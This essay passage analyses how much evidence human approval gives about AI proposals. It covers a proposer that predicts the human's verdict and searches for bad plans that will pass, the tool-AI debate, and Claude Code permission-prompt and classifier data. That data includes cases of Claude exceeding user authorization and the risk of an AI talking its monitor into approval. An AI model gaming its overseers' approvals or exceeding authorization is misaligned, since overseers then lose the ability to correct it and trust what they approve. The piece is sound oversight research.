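Up to now, the human has always known which plans are worth accepting. Suppose instead that 10% of plans are bad, meaning the human would refuse them if they fully understood them. The human accepts 90% of the good plans and 1% of the bad ones. If the proposer draws 1,000 plans at random, the human accepts 810 of the 900 good plans and one of the 100 bad ones. About 0.12% of accepted plans are therefore bad, so approval looks like an excellent safeguard.

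Now suppose the proposer can predict the human's answers and is looking for a bad plan that will pass. About one bad plan in 100 will. After considering 100 bad plans, the proposer has a 63% chance of having found one that will pass, and after 500 the chance is more than 99%. It shows the human only that plan, and the human approves it despite being as careful as before. When the plans were random, a yes multiplied the odds that a plan was good by 90, which is about 6.5 bits of evidence, but here a yes provides no evidence.

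In the earlier example, where the search continued until the human mistakenly said yes, the human first had to refuse about 1,000 plans and might have become suspicious. Here the proposer predicts those refusals itself and shows the human a single plan. The limit on overfitting also fails, because a system that can predict the judge can get as many answers as it has time to compute.

A more careful human does not solve the problem, because halving the error rate only doubles the number of plans the proposer has to consider. If the human wrongly accepts one bad plan in a million, the proposer has to consider a few million bad plans to find one that will be accepted. The search fails only if the human would reject every bad plan the proposer can find.

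The argument assumes that the human's mistakes are predictable. Suppose instead that the human has a 1% chance of approving any bad plan through inattention. The proposer then can't improve its chances by searching for a particular bad plan, and if it offers only bad plans, it gets a refusal 99 times in 100. This human is much safer than one with a rare blind spot and the same error rate on random plans, but a test that uses random plans will not distinguish them.

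### A human who suspects the choice

A human who knows that the proposer chose the plan may distrust it for that reason. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies this problem when the human often cannot evaluate the plan. In its main example, the proposer sees several plans and offers one. A plan with score x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the human, and the default is worth 0 to both. Scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so higher scores are rarer. About 86% of plans benefit both sides, and a random plan is worth 1 to the human on average.

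If the human can never evaluate the plan, the proposer offers the one with the highest score. The average highest score among K plans is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

With three plans to choose from, the average highest score is 1.83, so a human who approves without understanding gains 0.17 on average. With four, it is 2.08, and the human loses 0.08. The human should therefore refuse once the proposer has four or more plans to choose from, even though they should accept any one of those plans if it were drawn at random. With 1,000 plans, the average highest score is 7.49, and the human would lose 5.49 by approving without understanding.

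The outcome is more complicated if the human can sometimes evaluate the plan and the proposer doesn't know when. Suppose there are eight plans and the human understands the proposed one a quarter of the time. If the human always approved plans they didn't understand, the proposer would offer harmful ones too often for this to be wise. If the human always rejected such plans, a harmful plan could never pass, so the proposer would offer a beneficial one whenever it could, and approving plans without understanding them would then be safe. In the only equilibrium, the human approves about 17% of the plans they don't understand.

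In this equilibrium, the proposer offers a plan that benefits both sides 84% of the time, but the human accepts only 34% of its proposals. On average the proposer gains 0.58 and the human 0.10. Both sides would gain more if someone drew one of the eight plans at random instead of letting the proposer choose. The human would then always accept a plan they couldn't evaluate, and the average gains would be 0.90 for the proposer and 1.03 for the human. The proposer would gain even more, 1.47 to the human's 0.53, if it could commit to offering only plans that benefit both sides.

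The problem worsens as the proposer has more plans to choose from. It then offers a beneficial plan almost every time, but one that leaves the human barely better off than the default. Even a small risk of a harmful plan outweighs so small an expected benefit, and the approval rate falls towards 25%, which is how often the human understands the plan. A superintelligence would presumably consider far more than eight plans, so a human who reasoned this way would refuse most proposals they didn't understand, including good ones.

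One remedy is to help the human understand more plans. Ali, Mihm and Siga prove that this benefits both the human and the proposer up to a certain point. Surprisingly, the proposer doesn't become more honest over that range. It offers the same plans as before, but the human approves more of them.

Another remedy is to require the proposer to offer a menu of plans. If the menu has two plans and the human can never evaluate anything, the human can pick one at random. The proposer offers its two favourites, and the average score falls by half a point. Accepting is then worthwhile when there are up to six possible plans, instead of three. But a short menu can make approval rarer when there are many possible plans. If there are eight or more and the human understands the options a quarter of the time, the human refuses whenever they don't understand them. The overall approval rate is then about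 a quarter, compared with about a third for a single proposal.

The model assumes that the human knows how many plans there were and how their values were distributed. It also assumes that a random plan would benefit the human on average. A human dealing with a superintelligence might know none of this, and then could not work out how suspicious to be.

### An AI that only displays plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI that only shows people plans would be much safer than one that acts. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had written a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI safety. In one part, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

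Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the user free to take it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but then summarizes the result for the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software and replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display. For a tool, neither step involves maximizing anything about the user's reaction, so Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in what it displays. People could look at its plans, correct its mistakes and try again before anything happened in the world.

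Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objected that the display step hides most of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by pointing to billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as promised. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand. The AI would then have to choose among explanations by predicting what people would believe after reading each one. Yudkowsky argued that telling an AI to make suggestions without doing anything sounds safe only because the instruction is in English, and that the danger reappears when someone tries to write it as mathematics.

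In the discussion below the reply, Karnofsky made the proposal more precise. A program would compute the best policy, print it and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that were not trying to achieve anything. Yudkowsky answered that even a question about effects has to be limited to the effects people care about, because listing every consequence would take forever. A plan might free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection, and an AI that did not know music was valuable might not mention it. Karnofsky agreed that this sounded hard, but said that software developers had repeatedly solved such problems. For example, Google Maps' display helps people understand a route even though nobody could follow the raw calculations behind it.

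Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky claimed that approval was worthless or sufficient. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, sided with Yudkowsky on the mathematics but did not completely deny that a tool would be safer. Yudkowsky said he had tried, without much progress, to describe more precisely "what is being gained, and how much is being gained" when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

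Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the human's predicted reaction affects which plan the proposer shows. Karnofsky assumed that it doesn't, because the tool ranks plans by a score that ignores the human. Its plans would then have no special tendency to contain flaws the human would miss. Yudkowsky thought that a superhuman planner could hardly be useful without taking the human into account. The earlier error rates show how much this matters. The middle row of the table describes a tool whose score is so flawed that 99% of its highest-scoring plans are bad, but whose flaws are unrelated to the human's mistakes.

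| How the proposer picks plans | Bad plans per 1,000 proposals | Bad plans accepted | Good plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 1 | 810 | 0.12% |
| By a flawed score that ignores the verdict | 990 | 9.9 | 9 | 52% |
| By searching for bad plans that will pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

If Karnofsky's assumption is true, the human stops 99% of the bad plans even with a terrible score, compared with none in the last row. But removing the instruction to act is not enough to make the assumption true. The way the system chooses and explains its plans must also not depend on what people will approve. Karnofsky was thinking of programs whose steps people write separately. Training on verdicts can make a system attend to what its judge wants without anyone instructing it to, as Højmark and colleagues found with o3's grader.

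Karnofsky's plan to examine the output and adjust the program until the result looks safe raises a similar problem, even if the tool itself ignores the verdict. With the flawed score, a single proposal leads to a bad plan being carried out only about 1% of the time, because the human usually refuses. If the developers keep adjusting the program until the human says yes, and their adjustments are no better than random, they carry out a bad plan 52% of the time. If the adjustments improve the score until half of its proposals are good, only 1.1% of accepted plans are bad. The method depends on the developers learning from each refusal what was wrong with the plan, rather than only how to avoid the next refusal.

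## How much information real human approvals carry

The error rates in the examples so far were invented, but people now approve or refuse the actions of AI systems many times a day, and some figures on their answers are available. Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs computer programs. Until August 2026, it asked by default for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. It can also present a plan and wait for the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

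By the binary entropy formula, an answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits and an answer to a plan at most 0.96 bits. A yes provides 0.04 selection bits for a command and 0.71 for a plan. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, but the plans may also have been wrong more often than the commands. If 97% of commands are what the user wants, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them.

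These figures are only upper limits on how much information the verdicts carry, since random clicking at the same rates would produce the same entropy. They also pool many people and many kinds of request. If 39% of users rejected every plan and the rest accepted every plan, the pooled entropy would still be 0.96 bits, but each user's first answer would predict all their later ones.

Many users also avoid giving verdicts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%, or 0.37 bits per verdict, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to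 what they approve.

### One dangerous command in a session

An approval rate can't show whether people notice danger, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

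To turn this into bits, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the safe ones. In a million prompts, users then refuse 136 of the 1,000 dangerous commands and 29,970 of the 999,000 safe ones. A no raises the chance that the command is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.45%, and a yes lowers it to 0.089%.

Before the answer, the uncertainty about whether the command is dangerous is h(0.001), or 0.01141 bits. After it, the average uncertainty is 0.01126 bits. The mutual information between danger and verdict is the difference:

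I(danger; verdict) ≈ 0.00015 bits per prompt

At this rate, users would have to answer about 6,600 prompts to provide one bit about danger. A perfect judge would provide the full 0.0114 bits per answer, 75 times as much. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a user's answer would carry about ten times as much information as it does under the share assumed here. If users still refuse 3% of safe commands, an answer carries 0.00024 bits when they catch 17% of dangerous commands and 0.000008 bits when they catch 5%.

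The other refusals may also carry information. A user may refuse a harmless command because they want the job done differently, and that refusal carries information about their wishes, though not about danger. The total information in a verdict could therefore be much larger than 0.00015 bits, up to the ceiling of 0.19 bits.

The prompts can still be useful even though this number is so small. In 1,000 prompts, the user prevents 0.136 dangerous commands on average and refuses about 30 safe ones. Ignoring the time spent answering, the prompts are worthwhile if a dangerous command does more than about 220 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm. If the user catches only 5% of dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about 600 times.

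### How far to trust the study

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The testers who had answered more than 50 prompts before the swap may have been fast clickers from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

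Anthropic also had a product change to justify, because the article announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking for approval and use auto mode, in which a second AI model (the classifier) decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding the testers' verdicts to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

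Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. The sample also excluded unflagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

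The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, those rates give 0.0058 bits per action, about 38 times the figure for the testers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It lacked information about the user's wishes, which a verdict is supposed to supply.

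### Ten bits a second

Some of the shortage of information comes from the interface, because a person can express far more than one yes or no an hour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of human performance from most of a century and concluded that people process about 10 bits a second in almost everything they do, or about 36,000 bits an hour. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a person who gives one verdict an hour uses at most about 1/36,000 of that capacity.

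Typing is their first example. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, this comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by asking how many different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. The answer is about 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10 bits. The measure counts only differences that matter to the task, so it leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key.

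The rate is similar in tasks that finger speed does not limit. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in 11.8 bits a second. Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds means taking in 17.7 bits a second. The review's figures for reading are higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second. At those rates, a human could read the 60,000 bits of a 10,000-word plan in 22 to 36 minutes, but their yes-or-no answer would carry at most one bit.

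However, 36,000 bits an hour is an upper limit on how fast people could convey their wishes if they already knew them and only had to write them down. The typist's 10 bits a second come from the manuscript, so they reveal nothing about the typist's own wishes. Retyping the 10,000-word plan would take about 83 minutes, but deciding what a plan of that length should contain might take months.

A 60-character comment contains about 60 bits and takes six seconds to type. If only a tenth of those bits concerned the writer's wishes, the comment would still convey at least six times as much as a yes-or-no verdict. It helps only if the proposer takes it into account and can change the plan.

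The main criticism of the 10-bit figure is that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting them would give a vastly higher rate, but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Judging a plan is a conscious task, so the objection makes little difference here.

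Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies and fixed tasks, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist without showing up in them. If it does, a brain implant might let people steer an AI in much more detail, and Neuralink has promoted its implants as a way to increase the bandwidth between humans and machines. Jiang doubts that the gain would be nearly as large as the increase in recorded signals. An implant can pick up words that a person is considering, suppressing or merely reading, so it would in effect propose sentences, and the person would still have to approve the ones they mean to express.

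Jiang also points out that a short message can convey a lot when both sides share a language, a history and a situation, because it only has to update what they already have in common. For the same reason, a few answers can be enough for a proposer that already knows most of what the human wants.

### How often people agree about an AI's work

A verdict also conveys less when the person giving it is unsure or inconsistent. Researchers seldom know the right answer to a question of quality, but they can measure how often two people agree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

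A simple model converts agreement into bits. Suppose that one piece of work really is better, that each is equally likely to be, and that each expert independently picks the wrong one with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 71% implies an error rate e of about 18%. Each comparison then carries 1 − h(e), or 0.33 bits, by the formula for noisy answers. Singling out one of 2²⁰ plans would take at least 62 such comparisons, which is more than 62 hours of an expert's time.

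Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of AI-written arguments agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judging whether an AI's response broke a particular rule agreed on 89% of responses. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged whether AI-produced documents met precise criteria, such as containing a certain value, and their agreement was 99.8%. The table applies the same model to all four, which is only approximate where one answer was more common than the other.

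| What people judged | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 33% | 0.09 |
| Which piece of professional work is better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | 18% | 0.33 |
| Whether a response broke a given rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 89% | 6% | 0.68 |
| Whether a document meets a precise criterion (Singh and colleagues) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

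The model's estimate can be too high or too low. If two experts share a blind spot, they will agree and both be wrong, so the true figure is lower. If they disagree because they want different things, each expert's answer may carry a full bit about their own wishes but little information about a common standard. This difference matters for a system that serves many people but learns from a few. By the same kind of calculation, one expert's choice in the professional tasks provides only about 0.13 bits of information about what another expert would choose.

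Verdicts on whole pieces of work are probably nearer the middle of the table than the bottom. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers rated AI systems' work on typical banking tasks. A banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a piece of work acceptable when another banker had found it acceptable as when the other had not. But when one banker gave one of the better ratings, the others gave the same rating well under half the time. Approving a plan is a similar judgment, because the human has to weigh everything in the plan and give a single answer.

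Dividing the judgment into parts can recover much of the lost information. The tasks designed by Singh and colleagues have an average of 71 criteria each, so a full set of answers could carry up to 71 bits instead of one, though some criteria depend on others. But an expert first had to spend three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving the task and writing the criteria, so a human had already done the work that the AI was supposed to do. The near-perfect agreement also covers only the more important criteria, after the researchers had removed some of the easy passes.

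Asking reviewers to explain their choices is another way to get more information from each hour of reading. Patwardhan and colleagues asked their experts to justify each choice, and learned from the comments why the AI systems lost, which they could not have learned from the choices alone. Three of the systems lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while a fourth lost mainly because of formatting errors.

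### From commands to a superintelligence's plans

The upper limits apply to any proposer, because they depend only on the number of possible answers and how often the human gives each one. The measured error rates are much less certain to apply to a superintelligence's proposals. A person reviewing a single plan that could change the world would presumably study it more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon, and the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do not approve everything automatically. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

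A superintelligence that asked for approval many times a day would cause the same fatigue. If it asked rarely, each plan would cover more, and the human would have to judge all of it with a single yes or no.

The testers also had an easier task in two respects. Anyone who knew the tools and read the dangerous command attentively could see what was wrong with it, so the testers missed it mostly through inattention. Even the most careful reader might not recognize the danger in a superintelligence's plan. Nobody had chosen the command to get past the tester, whereas a proposer that can predict the verdict could search for a plan that will pass.

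Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, because Claude might talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier became worse at catching cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. A human judging a superintelligence could not easily ignore its explanations. A programmer can work out what a command will do by reading it, but if only the superintelligence can trace the consequences of its plan, the human has to rely on its explanation.
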